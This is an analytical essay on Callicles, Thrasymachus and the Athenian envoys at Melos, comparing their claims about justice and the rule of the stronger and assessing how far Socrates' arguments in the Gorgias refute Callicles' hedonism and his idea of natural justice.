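Without this assumption, justice can be "another's good" without harming the just person. Aristotle also says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1130a) that justice, alone of the virtues, seems to be another's good, because it concerns our dealings with other people. He still thinks a good man will want to be just. Thrasymachus adds that justice harms the just person, which does not follow from the phrase alone.

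The assumption is doubtful even when only money is at stake. If the two merchants could have made the same profit again the following year, but the honest one refuses to sail with the cheat, the cheat ends up with 70 drachmas. Fair dealing would have earned him 100 over the two years. Thrasymachus could reply that there are always other partners, and that a clever man hides his cheating. He could also say that a tyrant doesn't need partners, because he takes what he wants.

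But his own comparison with shepherds suggests that this is not the best way for a tyrant to get rich. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, the emperor Tiberius told governors who wanted to raise taxes that a good shepherd shears his flock and does not skin it. A ruler who leaves his subjects enough grain to sow can tax the next harvest. So a tyrant has a reason to limit what he takes from his subjects, but not to stop taking what belongs to them.

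## Do the three speakers hold the same doctrine?

The three speakers make different claims, though they are similar enough that readers may take them to defend one theory. A tyrant of the kind Thrasymachus admires, for example, might well have made the offer that Athens made to Melos. But the Athenian envoys said only that strong cities rule weak ones where they can. Callicles would add that Athens had a right to the island, and Thrasymachus' subject was who profits from the laws inside a city. Anastasopoulos, in *Does the Melian Dialogue serve as an emphatic continuation of Pericles' imperialist policy?* (2025), holds that the Athenians validated the views of Thrasymachus or Callicles by conquering other cities, but the conquest of Melos supports only the envoys' claim.

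| | Athenian envoys | Callicles | Thrasymachus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Describing | Debunking ordinary justice and justifying natural justice | Debunking, with admiration for the tyrant |
| Who is strong? | A city with superior forces | A gifted man, or a conquering king or people | Whoever rules a city |
| Does it appeal to nature? | Yes, as a compulsion | Yes, as a standard of right | No |
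| Who makes the laws, and for whom? | They do not say | The weak majority, for themselves | The rulers, for themselves |
| What becomes of the word "justice"? | It keeps its usual meaning, but they exclude it from the talks | It has one meaning by convention and another by nature | It keeps its usual meaning, but just people are dupes |

The envoys claim the least of the three, so they give an opponent the least to attack, while Callicles claims the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers him less of a threat to Plato than his eloquence suggests, because he relies on theories of human nature, virtue, politics and the good life that Plato thinks he can prove false. But the envoys' modest claim is also less useful to the strong, because it doesn't settle whether an Athenian general has a right to Melos, whereas Callicles would say that he does.

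Even Callicles keeps only part of the idea of justice, since he never lists it among the virtues of his superior man. He praises intelligence and courage, and says that for a man with the power to rule, nothing could be more disgraceful than moderation and justice (492b). He therefore uses "natural justice" to mean an arrangement in which the right people prevail, not a trait of character. It places no demands on the man who benefits.

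### Whom do the laws serve?

Knoll points out that Callicles and Thrasymachus both ask where law comes from and whose interests it serves. Callicles answers that it serves the weak, and Thrasymachus that it serves the strong.

Callicles and Thrasymachus disagree partly about what "strong" means. Callicles measures strength by a man's natural gifts, and Thrasymachus measures it by his control of the government. Athens, for example, required the rich to maintain warships. Both men would agree that the majority gained from this law and the rich paid for it. Callicles could call it a device of the weak majority for holding down their betters, while Thrasymachus would say that the majority are the stronger, because they rule, and that they made the law for their own benefit.

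Callicles and Thrasymachus disagree more deeply about tyranny. If a tyrant forbids his subjects to carry weapons, Thrasymachus can easily explain the law, but Callicles cannot say that the weak invented it to protect themselves. He could reply that the ban is natural justice if the tyrant is a superior man. But then some laws come from the strong, and his account of the origin of law fits only cities where the majority rules.

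An ambitious man would also learn different lessons from Callicles and Thrasymachus. Callicles thinks laws restrain the strong, so the man should break them. If he agreed with Thrasymachus that laws serve the rulers, he should instead get control of them and hope that everyone else goes on obeying. A tyrant who had studied with Thrasymachus would praise justice in public, because he benefits when other people are just.

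The Athenian envoys' principle would be unaffected if Callicles and Thrasymachus were both wrong about where laws come from, because no lawgiver had authority over both Athens and Melos.

### From cities to a gifted man

Callicles moves from conquest between peoples to one man trampling on the rules of his own city. The step is easy to miss because his example, Xerxes, was both one man and the ruler of an empire. When Xerxes marched on Greece, the stronger party, if there was one, was Persia. But Callicles needs the example to show something about Xerxes himself, or about a man in Athens who has no army.

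The Athenian envoys speak broadly of "the divine" and "the human", which could include individuals, but they apply their principle only to cities. Athenians had good reason not to extend it to individuals. In the funeral speech that Thucydides gives him, Pericles praises Athens for treating its citizens equally under the law in their private disputes (2.37). An Athenian could consistently believe that his city will rule whomever it can and that no citizen may do the same to his fellow citizens.

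Callicles' argument, with the step made explicit, runs as follows:

1. Between cities, it is just for the stronger to rule the weaker.
2. A gifted man is stronger than his fellow citizens.
3. Therefore it is just for him to rule them.

Callicles' inference from cities to citizens is invalid as it stands. He has to add that whatever makes rule by the stronger just between cities is also present between fellow citizens. If that feature is strength alone, then the citizens rule justly whenever they join forces and hold the gifted man down. If it is the lack of a common law and a common judge, the conclusion does not follow, because citizens have a common law and a common judge. Callicles would do better to say that the superior party deserves to rule. But then he has to show that conquering cities deserve their conquests, and defeating a neighbour does not prove this.

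Thomas Hobbes saw a further difference between cities and persons. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that kings are always in a posture of war towards one another, with forts and guns on their frontiers. This does not cause the misery that lawless individuals would suffer, he thought, because kings protect the industry of their subjects. People can farm and trade behind a guarded frontier, which they could not do if each had to guard his own door every night.

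Cities also owe their strength to the restraint that Callicles wants his gifted man to throw off. A Greek warship needed about 170 oarsmen pulling in time, and Athens could overpower Melos because thousands of men had obeyed orders and taken their turn. An oarsman who acted like Callicles' hero would seize the ship, and a fleet full of such men would not have reached the island.

Reasoning from cities to persons is not always a mistake. In the *Republic*, Socrates looks for justice in a city first because he thinks it will be easier to see there (368d–369a), but he then says that he and his companions must test the result on the individual, and go back to the city if it does not fit (434d–435a). Callicles reasons from cities to persons without making this test.

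Other speakers in Thucydides do compare cities with individuals. As part of his argument from human nature, Diodotus says that cities take greater risks than individuals, because the stakes are higher and each man in a crowd overrates himself (3.45). He uses this to explain why people make mistakes, not to give them a right to rule. Alcibiades, the young general who persuaded Athens to attack Sicily in 415, comes closest to Callicles. He tells the assembly that it is not unfair for a man with good reason for pride to refuse to be on a level with others (6.16). Unlike Callicles' hero, though, he is asking the voters for a command.

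### Did Plato have Thucydides' Athenians in mind?

The best evidence of a direct link is the wording. The envoys say that men rule by a compulsion of nature and call this a *nomos*, and Callicles says that Xerxes followed "the law of nature". Fifth-century writers often set nature and *nomos* against each other, yet both texts join them to make the same point about conquest. Plato could have borrowed the idea, because Thucydides probably died around 400 and Plato wrote the *Gorgias* in the 380s. Plato probably knew the *History*, because in his *Menexenus* Socrates recites a funeral speech, credited to Pericles' companion Aspasia, that many scholars read as a reply to the one in Thucydides.

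But Callicles never mentions Melos. If Plato was thinking of the envoys, it is odd that Callicles defends conquest by citing two failed Persian invasions instead of Athens' complete success at Melos. Plato may have wanted his readers to notice that an Athenian was praising Xerxes, who burned Athens. Or he may not have been thinking of Melos at all.

The idea was common enough that Plato and Thucydides could have met it separately. Thucydides also gives versions of it to Hermocrates of Syracuse and to the Spartan general Brasidas, who tells his troops that in their cities a few men rule the many and gained this power only by winning battles (4.126). Either Greeks in several cities used this argument, or Thucydides added it to their speeches himself.

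Anderson traces the envoys' arguments to the sophists. He treats the Melian dialogue as further evidence that a sophistic challenge to justice existed and that people outside the sophists' circle knew of it. The envoys set nature against justice, as Antiphon does, but go further by suggesting that a powerful city cannot hold back. Anderson adds that Thucydides was said to have studied with both Gorgias and Antiphon. The Melian leaders met the envoys in private because the people might hear "seductive" arguments and no refutation (5.85), and Anderson sees a fear of sophists in this reason. The commentator Simon Hornblower had suggested that these leaders, who were oligarchs, feared that Athenian democracy would appeal to the people, but Anderson replies that this doesn't explain the worry about refutation.

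The evidence about Thucydides' teachers is weak, since it comes from Philostratus, who wrote in the third century AD, and from a Byzantine encyclopedia. A politician also does not need to have heard of sophists to worry about a skilled speaker whom nobody interrupts.

Anderson is more convincing when he points out that the envoys, Antiphon and the Wrong Argument in the *Clouds* all set aside the gods who punish injustice. But he also takes the envoys' remark that safety goes with advantage, while justice and honour bring danger (5.107), as their reason for thinking that injustice is advantageous. In context, they are explaining why Sparta, a cautious city, will not risk rescuing Melos. The remark implies that justice can be dangerous, but it is not a general recommendation of injustice.

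Jacqueline de Romilly's *The Great Sophists in Periclean Athens* argues that the sophists criticized traditional beliefs without preaching domination, and that ambitious men like Callicles treated this criticism as a licence to dominate. Callicles fits this description, since he despises professional teachers of virtue and is starting a political career. The envoys fit it less well, because they claim no such licence. The safest conclusion is that all three speakers draw on arguments that educated Athenians already knew. Callicles' speech may also draw directly on Thucydides, but there is little sign of this for Thrasymachus, who never appeals to nature.

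### Harbours, walls and tribute

Whether or not Plato had read the Melian dialogue, he connected Callicles with the Athenian empire. Late in the *Gorgias* (515c–519b), Socrates turns to Miltiades, Themistocles, Cimon and Pericles, statesmen whom Callicles admires and who between them had led Athens against Persia and built up its power. He asks whether they made the citizens better people. He says he has heard that Pericles made them idle, cowardly, talkative and greedy by introducing payment for public service. He compares Pericles to a bad keeper who takes over gentle donkeys that end up kicking and biting, because the Athenians respected Pericles at first but convicted him of theft near the end of his life.

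Socrates admits that these men were better than living politicians at giving the city what it wanted. But he compares them to a baker, a cook and a wine seller, who fatten their customers and ruin their health. He says they stuffed the city with harbours, dockyards, walls and tribute, with no thought for moderation or justice, and that people call it great when it is swollen and festering.

The envoys demanded tribute from Melos. Socrates argues that the empire was bad for the Athenians themselves, rather than objecting that the subject cities suffered. His argument answers Callicles and the envoys on their own terms, because both assume that the conqueror gains.

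But Socrates' test of a statesman is unfair. According to Thucydides, the Athenians fined Pericles when plague and invasion had made them miserable, and soon afterwards elected him general again (2.65). The fine looks like the act of people in distress, not proof that he had corrupted them. Socrates also fails his own test, since he claims to be one of the few Athenians, if not the only one, who practise true politics (521d), yet Athenian jurors condemned him to death.

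His diagnosis of the empire does not depend on that test, and Thucydides gives it some support. Greed helped send the Athenian fleet to its destruction in Sicily. When the assembly voted for the attack, Thucydides writes, the ordinary soldiers and citizens hoped to earn money at once and to win an empire that would pay them forever (6.24).

### A decline in three stages?

Thorne (2021), in *Liberation and Authority*, finds a deeper likeness between the *History*, the *Gorgias* and the first book of the *Republic*. He argues that in each work an older ethical order loses its authority, and its collapse gives rise to a "subjective spirit", an outlook in which people try to free themselves from every limit. He divides Thucydides' Athens into the city under Pericles, the city after Pericles and the city of Alcibiades. The *Gorgias* follows the same progression from Gorgias to Polus to Callicles,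 and *Republic* 1 from the elderly Cephalus to his son Polemarchus to Thrasymachus.

According to Schlosser's *Review of Liberation and Authority* (2021), Thorne supports the first of these sequences by arguing that Thucydides' Pericles could act or hold back as the situation required, whereas Alcibiades could only act, and put himself in the place of the city. The sequences in Plato are easy to see without Thorne's theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes both dialogues as moving from age to youth and from respectability to open ruthlessness.

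But the envoys' doctrine predates the decline. In 432, when Pericles was leading the city, Athenians told the Spartans that the stronger always hold down the weaker. Pericles later warned his fellow citizens that their empire was like a tyranny, perhaps unjust to take but now dangerous to give up (2.63). Anastasopoulos therefore reads the Melian dialogue as a faithful continuation of Pericles' imperialism. Thorne could answer that Pericles had the same principles but better judgment, since he advised the Athenians not to expand the empire during the war. That seems right, but it would mean that Athenian self-control declined, rather than respect for the rights of weaker cities.

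Thucydides and Plato also disagree about when Athens went wrong. Thucydides thinks that Athens was at its greatest under Pericles and that his successors ruined it. Socrates in the *Gorgias* thinks Pericles caused the city's disease, and he predicts that when the crisis comes, the Athenians will mistakenly praise Pericles and blame Callicles and Alcibiades (519a–b).

Schlosser mainly objects that Thorne contrasts private whim with an "objective order" without defining that order or explaining how it could gain authority. Callicles also claims to have found an order beyond human opinion, so saying that he threw off all limits assumes that nature does not favour the strong. Thorne's pattern is better evidence that the speakers faced a similar situation than that they shared a doctrine, because people who stop trusting tradition can still disagree about whether it had served the strong or the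 weak.

### How Plato later combined them

Plato's *Laws*, a late dialogue whose main speaker is an unnamed Athenian, does combine these strands. In R. G. Bury's translation (1926), the Athenian lists seven claims to rule (690a–c). Parents claim to rule children, the noble the ignoble, the old the young, masters their slaves, the stronger the weaker and the wise the ignorant, and the seventh claim belongs to whoever wins a lottery. He says that the rule of the stronger is common among all creatures and "according to nature", a phrase he credits to Pindar, whom Callicles had also quoted. But he thinks the claim of the wise is the greatest, and that the rule of law over willing subjects is also natural.

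The Athenian adds that these claims conflict. A strong son can claim to rule his feeble father, and the father can claim to rule the son as his parent and elder. Callicles treats strength as the only claim that nature supports, whereas the Athenian treats it as one of several conflicting claims.

When the Athenian later restates Thrasymachus' thesis (714b–d), he says its defenders call it the "natural" definition of justice. He then links it to the claim of the stronger and quotes Pindar again (714e). Plato thus attaches Callicles' appeal to nature to Thrasymachus' account of law, which turns a remark about how governments behave into a ground for their right to rule.

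Plato's Athenian replies that laws are not true laws unless they serve the whole city, and that "justice" is an empty name where one faction has won power and shuts out the losers (715a–b). He admits that this has happened thousands of times. Thrasymachus could accept almost all of this, because it confirms his account of how actual governments behave. The Athenian's remedy is aimed more at Callicles. He would give the highest office to the citizen most obedient to the laws, which is nearly the opposite of giving it to the man who tramples on them.

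In Book 10 of Plato's *Laws* (889e–890a), the Athenian describes a more radical teaching, which he blames for impiety and civil strife among the young. Its teachers say that the gods exist only by convention, that nothing is just by nature, and that people keep changing what counts as just. They also hold that whatever a man wins by force is most just, and that living according to nature means ruling others rather than being their slave under the law. Anderson reports David Sedley's argument that the Sisyphus fragment, or a longer work containing it, was one of the texts Plato had in mind. The fragment's speaker, however, praises law for ending the rule of force.

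None of the three earlier speakers held this whole combination. Callicles agreed that the natural life is to dominate, but he thought some things are just by nature. The envoys kept their belief in the gods and said nothing about how a private man should live. Thrasymachus admired the tyrant without calling his life natural. The combination is also hard to defend, because if nothing is just by nature, a man who takes his neighbour's land by force cannot cite nature to prove the land is justly his.

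## Does Socrates refute Callicles?

Unlike the teachers whom Plato's Athenian condemns in the *Laws*, Callicles is there to defend himself, and Socrates spends most of the second half of the *Gorgias* questioning him. Before he starts, Socrates says that anyone who tests how another person lives needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness (487a). He claims to find all three in Callicles, and concludes that whatever they agree on will be the truth (487e).

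Socrates usually argues by getting a speaker to accept several claims and then showing that they contradict something he has already said. As Roberts points out about the refutation of Polus, such an argument seems to show only that the speaker must give up one of his beliefs, but Socrates takes it as proof that his own conclusion is true. So even if Callicles contradicts himself, a more careful defender could drop whatever caused the contradiction and still hold that the strong may rule the weak.

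### Are the many stronger than the one?

Socrates begins by asking whether "superior", "better" and "stronger" mean the same thing, and Callicles says plainly that they do. Socrates then argues as follows (488d–489b):

1. The superior, the better and the stronger are the same people.
2. The many are by nature superior to one man, and they make the laws that hold him down.
3. So the laws of the many are the laws of the better, and are fine by nature.
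4. The many believe that equal shares are just and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
5. So both beliefs are true by nature as well as by convention.

Callicles can hardly deny the second premise, since he has just complained that the many tame gifted men as if they were lions. If the conclusion held, it would also restore Socrates' refutation of Polus, because doing wrong would then be more shameful by nature than suffering it.

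But the last step goes too far. If whatever the stronger lay down is just by nature, then equal shares are just in Athens because the Athenian majority is stronger there. In Persia, where the king is stronger, it would be just by nature for him to have more. Natural justice would vary from place to place, as conventions do. The argument shows that Callicles' principle can support the democracy he despises, but not that nature favours equality.

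Callicles protests that he never meant that a crowd of slaves, useful only for their muscles, could get together and make law (489c). By the better he means the wiser, and he agrees that one wise man should rule ten thousand fools and have more than they do (490a). Socrates does not object to the wise man's rule. McCornack argues in *Socratic Callicles, Calliclean Socrates* that the two men are less opposed than most readers think, because they share an elitist criticism of Athenian democracy. At this point, at least, they disagree mainly about whether the wise ruler should have more.

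Socrates asks Callicles to imagine a group of strong and weak people who share a supply of food and drink. One of them is a doctor, who knows more about food than the others. He ought to hand out the rations, but he will suffer if he eats the most, and if he is the weakest he should perhaps get the least (490b–c). When Socrates then asks whether the best weaver should wear the largest coat and the best shoemaker should walk about in the biggest shoes, Callicles calls this drivel.

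Socrates' examples are more relevant than Callicles admits. Callicles had assumed that whoever should rule should also have more, but the doctor's knowledge is a reason to let him divide the food, not to give him extra. Callicles could object that Socrates has chosen goods that a person can use only in limited amounts, while a man can always find a use for more money. That seems true, but it shows only that the superior man could enjoy a larger share, not that he deserves one.

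Pressed again, Callicles says that the superior are those who understand public affairs and are brave enough to carry out their plans without going soft (491b). Socrates complains that Callicles keeps changing his answer, from the stronger to the wiser to the braver.

Once "superior" means intelligent and brave rather than able to prevail, Callicles can no longer use animals and conquering cities as evidence, because a victory need not show who is superior. A city may win because it has more ships. Callicles could answer that intelligence and courage bring victory in the long run, but then the Athenian majority, who had governed for several generations, would have a good claim to both qualities. So either his examples from nature are relevant and the democracy is just, or he can condemn the democracy but must find other support for the rule of the wise and brave. Socrates does not spell out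 this dilemma, but it is the most damaging result of the discussion.

### The leaking jars

Callicles has still not said what the superior should have more of. His answer emerges when Socrates asks whether these rulers will also rule themselves, that is, control their own pleasures and desires (491d–e). The Greeks called this virtue *sophrosyne*, or moderation. Callicles replies that moderate people are simpletons. He says nobody can be happy as a slave to anyone, so a man should let his desires grow as strong as possible and use his courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Most people cannot do this, he claims, so they hide their weakness by calling self-indulgence disgraceful (491e–492a).

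Callicles explains the praise of moderation the same way he explained the praise of equality. Even if he is right about people's motives, that does not show that self-indulgence is good. A poor man may condemn rich food out of envy, but the food may still be unhealthy.

Socrates first tries to change Callicles' mind with two images. In the first, a story he has heard, the foolish in the underworld carry water in a sieve to a leaking jar. The jar stands for the part of the soul that has desires, which in foolish people can never hold anything (493a–c). According to *Socrates' Refutation of Calliclean Hedonism* (2022), the story's point is that Callicles recommends endless repetition of the same toil, much like the punishment Greeks expected wrongdoers to suffer in Hades.

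The second image comes from the same school, probably that of Pythagoras according to a note in the Perseids text of the dialogue. Two men each have many jars, for wine, honey, milk and other things that are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he fills them and can then relax. The other man's jars leak, and he has to keep filling them day and night or suffer terrible distress (493d–494a). Socrates compares the first man to the moderate person and the second to the self-indulgent one.

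Callicles is not persuaded, and says that a man whose jars are full no longer has any pleasure and lives like a stone, since a pleasant life consists in the greatest possible inflow (494a–b). If each man's jars hold ten measures in total, the man with sound jars pours in ten and stops. The man with leaky jars pours 3,650 in a year if he loses and replaces ten a day. If only the pouring gives pleasure, he has 365 times as much pleasure as the first man.

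Socrates' image of the jars depends on the assumption that people want to have their desires satisfied, whereas Callicles thinks they want to enjoy the process of satisfying them. The contrast between the man with sound jars and the man with leaky ones is also too sharp, because everybody's jars leak to some extent, and even a moderate man gets hungry again by evening. Socrates also says that the supplies are hard to get, but a king has servants to fetch them.

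The image of the leaking jars is more effective against Callicles' claim that a happy man cannot be anyone's slave, because their owner is "compelled" to go on pouring. Callicles could reply that a man who does what he wants is not a slave. Socrates would then need to explain how one part of a person can enslave the rest, as Plato does in the *Republic* by dividing the soul. Without that explanation, the image still gives a strong man a reason for caution, since the more he needs, the more he will suffer if his power fails.

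Socrates remarks that a large inflow requires a large outflow, and compares Callicles' ideal life to that of a plover, a bird that supposedly excreted while it ate. He then asks whether a man who spends his whole life scratching an itch is happy, and Callicles says that he is (494c–d). When Socrates asks the same about men who take the passive role in sex with other men, Callicles asks whether Socrates is ashamed of himself.

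Charles Kahn, a historian of philosophy, thinks this example is enough to refute Callicles. Greeks assumed that such men were prostitutes and denied them the rights of citizens, so an ambitious politician could not approve of them. Jenks (2007), in *The Sounds of Silence*, replies that a pleasure may be politically ruinous, and disgusting to Callicles, without being bad. This seems right. Socrates has shown that Callicles cares about more than pleasure, but Callicles could attribute his disgust to convention, as he did other people's disapproval of self-indulgence.

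Callicles says that the pleasant and the good are the same, and explains that he says so to avoid contradicting himself (495a). Socrates objects that Callicles will be no use as a partner in the discussion if he says what he does not believe, but Callicles insists that he means it. Socrates' next two arguments are against the view that pleasure is the good, which philosophers call hedonism.

According to Jenks, John Beversluis thinks that Socrates has trapped Callicles into a position he does not really hold. Jenks replies that without unrestricted hedonism Callicles would be a different character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a view between the two. It says that Callicles accepts hedonism in order to reject moderation, and that self-assertion on a grand scale excites him more than pleasure does. This reading fits the text best, since Callicles begins by admiring conquerors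 and calls scratching an itch pleasant only because Socrates corners him.

### Drinking when thirsty

Socrates' first argument against hedonism turns on how good and bad, and pleasure and pain, come and go (495e–497d):

1. Doing well and doing badly are opposites, like health and disease, so nobody can be in both conditions at once or leave both at once.
2. A thirsty man who drinks feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking at once.
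3. When he has had enough, the pain and the pleasure stop together.
4. So pleasure is not the same as doing well, and pain is not the same as doing badly.

The conclusion follows, because two things cannot be identical if something is true of one but not the other. Scholars have therefore attacked the premises.

Terence Irwin denies the first premise because a person can be well off in some ways and badly off in others. Jenks replies that Socrates means well off and badly off in the same respect. A man may be both rich and friendless, but not both rich and poor. Similarly, Jenks argues, a patient halfway through a course of antibiotics is better in one respect and still sick in another, whereas a thirsty person who is drinking feels pain and pleasure in the same place at the same moment.

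Other objections concern the second premise. Aristotle observed that someone can enjoy a pleasant smell without first having suffered from an unpleasant one. Jenks answers that Socrates needs only some cases in which pleasure and pain occur together. Beversluis thinks that relief always comes a little after the remedy, as when an aspirin takes time to work, but Jenks points out that people who jump into a swimming pool on a hot day notice no delay. Plato himself seems to have had second thoughts. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates rubs his newly unchained leg and remarks that pleasure and pain do not come to a person at the same time, although anyone who gets one is almost bound to get the other as well (60b–c).

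Even if a thirsty man feels pleasure and pain at once as he drinks, a hedonist has a better reply than any of these. Suppose the pain of his thirst counts as minus four and the pleasure of his drink as plus six. His condition as a whole is then plus two, and it cannot be minus two at the same time. Doing well and doing badly exclude each other because they describe this total. The pleasure and the pain are parts of the total, so they can occur together and stop together.

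Jenks believes that Socrates' argument rules out the sort of hedonism he associates with Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who judged pleasures by their quantity. Since "good" and "pleasant" behave differently, Jenks argues, a better pleasure cannot simply be a more pleasant one. But we should expect this difference between a total and its parts. Socrates' argument refutes the crude claim, which Callicles accepted, that to feel a pleasure is to be doing well. It does not refute the claim that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains.

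Jenks also considers the worry that the argument depends only on how people use words. Callicles calls Socrates' questions petty (497b), and he might have added that the way people talk about pleasure does not settle what is good. Jenks thinks Callicles' later refusal to go on speaking removes this worry, because silence is the only way he can save his position. That is hard to accept, since Callicles may have stopped answering because he had no reply or because he was bored, and in either case his silence does not make the argument's premises true.

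### Cowards and fools

The next argument (497d–499b) is simpler, and it brings together two things that Callicles has said. He thinks that pleasure is the good, and he also thinks that intelligent and brave men are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. Pleasure is the good.
2. Good people are good because good things are present in them.
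3. Good people are the intelligent and brave.
4. Fools and cowards sometimes feel as much pleasure as the intelligent and brave, or more.
5. So bad people are sometimes as good as good people, or better.

Socrates supports the fourth premise with an example from war. When the enemy withdraws, cowards are as glad as brave men, and Callicles concedes that they may be gladder. He also thinks that cowards may suffer more when the enemy advances. If a brave man's fear comes to minus two and his relief to plus two, and a coward's to minus five and plus five, both total zero. Either way, the brave man has no more pleasure on balance than the coward, so Callicles cannot call him better on the basis of pleasure.

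The Encyclopedia treats the second premise as undeniable, but it is less obvious than it sounds. Socrates says that beauty makes a person beautiful by being present in her, but having money in his house does not make a man good. A hedonist could say that pleasure makes a man's life good without making him a good man. He would then need another account of what a good man is, and the natural one is that a good man has intelligence and courage, which are good because they help him get pleasure.

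Callicles has some basis for this reply, since he had said that the superior man uses his courage and intelligence to serve his appetites (492a). The Encyclopedia gives two reasons for rejecting it. Greek cities were so often at war that a coward might have a better chance of surviving than a brave man, and Callicles admires his heroes for what they are, not because he has calculated what their courage will gain them.

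If the enemy in the battle retreated because brave men stood their ground, courage did produce pleasure, but the cowards got as much of it as the brave men. Courage can therefore be useful to an army without being the best policy for each soldier. Callicles also mentions kings' sons among the people who would be fools to restrain themselves (492b). A prince who inherits a full treasury needs little courage or intelligence to fill his jars. If the virtues are only means to pleasure, he lives as well as the lion who breaks free by his own strength.

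The reply that superior men's qualities are means to pleasure also doesn't support natural justice. If superior men are simply the best at getting what they want, it remains unclear why that skill should entitle them to more, since a burglar's skill at stealing silver doesn't entitle him to it.

Socrates shows that Callicles cannot consistently hold both that pleasure is the good and that the intelligent and brave are better men, unless he stops admiring them for their own sake. Jenks reports that most commentators conclude that the argument refutes Callicles but not hedonism, since a hedonist who did not care about boldness would have nothing to give up.

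Callicles replies that he, like everyone else, thinks some pleasures better than others (499b). Socrates calls this a trick, since Callicles had insisted on the opposite. He then gets Callicles to agree that good pleasures are those that do some good, such as pleasures of eating that make the body healthy, and that people should pursue pleasure for the sake of the good. Callicles also agrees that it takes an expert to tell good pleasures from bad (499c–500a).

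These admissions undo his advice to let the appetites grow as large as possible. He might still have meant that the better pleasures are those that bring more pleasure in the long run, a position Socrates explores in Plato's *Protagoras*. A hedonist of that kind would refuse the last cup of wine if the headache would outweigh the pleasure of drinking it. He would need some moderation, but he would have no reason to be just when he could steal without suffering for it.

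### A soul in good order

Socrates therefore needs a positive argument that the just and moderate man lives better. He starts from the crafts (503e–504d). Builders and shipwrights fit parts together in a definite order, and a house or ship is good when it has that order. Trainers and doctors bring order to the body, which makes it healthy and strong. Socrates says the corresponding order in the soul is justice and moderation. Doctors let healthy people eat as much as they like but restrain the sick, and he argues that a soul in bad condition is likewise better off with restraint than with licence (505a–b).

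At this point Callicles says that he does not care what Socrates thinks and has answered only to please Gorgias. Socrates remarks that Callicles cannot bear to receive the correction they have been discussing. Gorgias wants to hear the rest, so Socrates finishes the argument by asking and answering his own questions (506c–507c):

1. Each thing is good through the order that is proper to it.
2. An orderly soul is moderate, so the moderate soul is good.
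3. A moderate person does what is fitting towards gods and human beings, so he is pious and just. He is also brave, because he stands firm where he ought to.
4. A good person does well whatever he does, and whoever does well is happy.
5. So the moderate person is happy, and the self-indulgent one is wretched.

Socrates' comparison of the soul with houses and bodies makes it plausible that a soul in chaos works badly. A man whose desires conflict will finish little, even as a tyrant. But order alone does not make a soul good, since a pirate crew can be well organized. Callicles' superior man also has a kind of order, with intelligence and courage serving his appetites. To show that this is the wrong order for a human soul, Socrates would have to say what the soul's parts are and what each is for, which he barely begins to do in the *Gorgias*.

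The third step also assumes what Callicles denies. Everyone may agree that a sensible man treats others as is fitting, but Callicles thinks it fitting for a superior man to take what his inferiors own. Socrates therefore cannot use the word "fitting" to get from moderation to ordinary justice without first showing that Callicles is wrong about natural justice. For example, a conqueror who eats plainly and keeps his temper would be moderate in the usual sense but could still be unjust.

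The fourth step relies on a Greek phrase, *eu prattein*, which can mean either acting well or faring well. An honest merchant who goes bankrupt after paying his debts has acted well, but most Greeks would have said he fared badly. Socrates may be right that the honest man is happier, but the double meaning does not prove it.

Socrates also argues that a man who lives like a robber cannot share anything with others, and that without sharing there is no friendship, so neither men nor gods will love him (507e). This ought to trouble Callicles, who wants his superior man to have friends. He had complained that justice would stop a ruler from giving more to his friends than to his enemies (492c). Still, a man may be fair to his friends and rob everyone else, so the loss of friendship gives him a reason to limit his greed at home but little reason to spare a distant island such as Melos.

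### Geometrical equality

Socrates next appeals to the order of the universe and accuses Callicles of neglecting "geometrical equality", or shares in proportion to merit (508a). For example, if three men with merits of three, two and one divide twelve measures of barley in this way, they receive six, four and two measures, which is two for each unit of merit.

If the best man takes eight measures instead, he has eight thirds of a measure for each of his three units of merit. The other two men have three units between them and four measures left, or four thirds for each unit. He has counted each unit of his own merit as twice one of theirs. On this account, *pleonexia* is wrong because it breaks the proportion.

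Callicles could accept the mathematics of proportion but dispute the merits. He might say that the right ratio is a hundred to one to one, which would give the best man almost all the barley. Socrates gives no way of measuring merit here, so we cannot use proportion to work out how much the superior man should have. But proportion does expose a conflict in Callicles' position. If he bases the strong man's claim on merit, the claim is only as large as the merit. He cannot also say that the man should have whatever would satisfy his appetites at their largest, because a man's appetite can grow without his becoming any better.

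### What Callicles could keep

Scholars disagree about how far Socrates' refutation succeeds. Jenks reports that John Cooper considers it plainly unsuccessful, and suspects that Plato knew this and was expressing his own growing doubts about Socratic ethics. Jenks himself thinks the refutation is complete and cogent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barney distinguishes four parts of Callicles' position: his attack on convention, natural justice, his account of the virtues, and his hedonism. She argues that Socrates argues only against the last two, and that it is an open question whether Callicles could restate the others without them.

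Socrates did attack natural justice directly in his argument about the many, but he dropped that line once Callicles changed what he meant by "superior". Roberts agrees that this direct reply fails, and argues that Socrates answers Callicles' objection to the refutation of Polus indirectly, by attacking the views of moderation and the good life behind it. This explains why so much of the conversation concerns pleasure. Callicles thinks that suffering wrong is worse than doing it because the victim loses what makes life good. If a good life does not consist in satisfying one's appetites, he loses that reason. But his claim could still be true, and his objection that Socrates switched between two senses of "shameful" does not depend on hedonism.

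A reader can test Barney's suggestion by removing hedonism from Callicles' position. His superior man now wants power because he believes ruling is the finest thing a man can do, and he controls his appetites so that they don't distract him. Socrates' arguments about the jars, the thirsty man and the coward no longer apply to this position. The example of the doctor with the rations still does, because Callicles has to explain why fitness to rule entitles a man to more, and so does the dilemma over what "superior" means. These two objections leave natural justice in this form unproved, but they don't refute it.

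Socrates leaves Callicles' attack on convention almost unanswered. He never shows that the majority make laws for the good of everyone. But even if Callicles is right that they make laws for their own benefit, it does not follow that an able man has a right to rule them.

### Why Callicles is not persuaded

Callicles had warned that a philosopher could not defend himself in court. Socrates replies that doing wrong harms a man more than suffering it, so the most shameful helplessness is being unable to keep oneself from doing wrong (509b–c). He says that arguments of iron and adamant hold this conclusion in place, but that he does not know how the matter really stands, only that nobody he has met can deny it without looking ridiculous (508e–509a). This is more modest than his earlier promise that whatever he and Callicles agreed on would be the truth.

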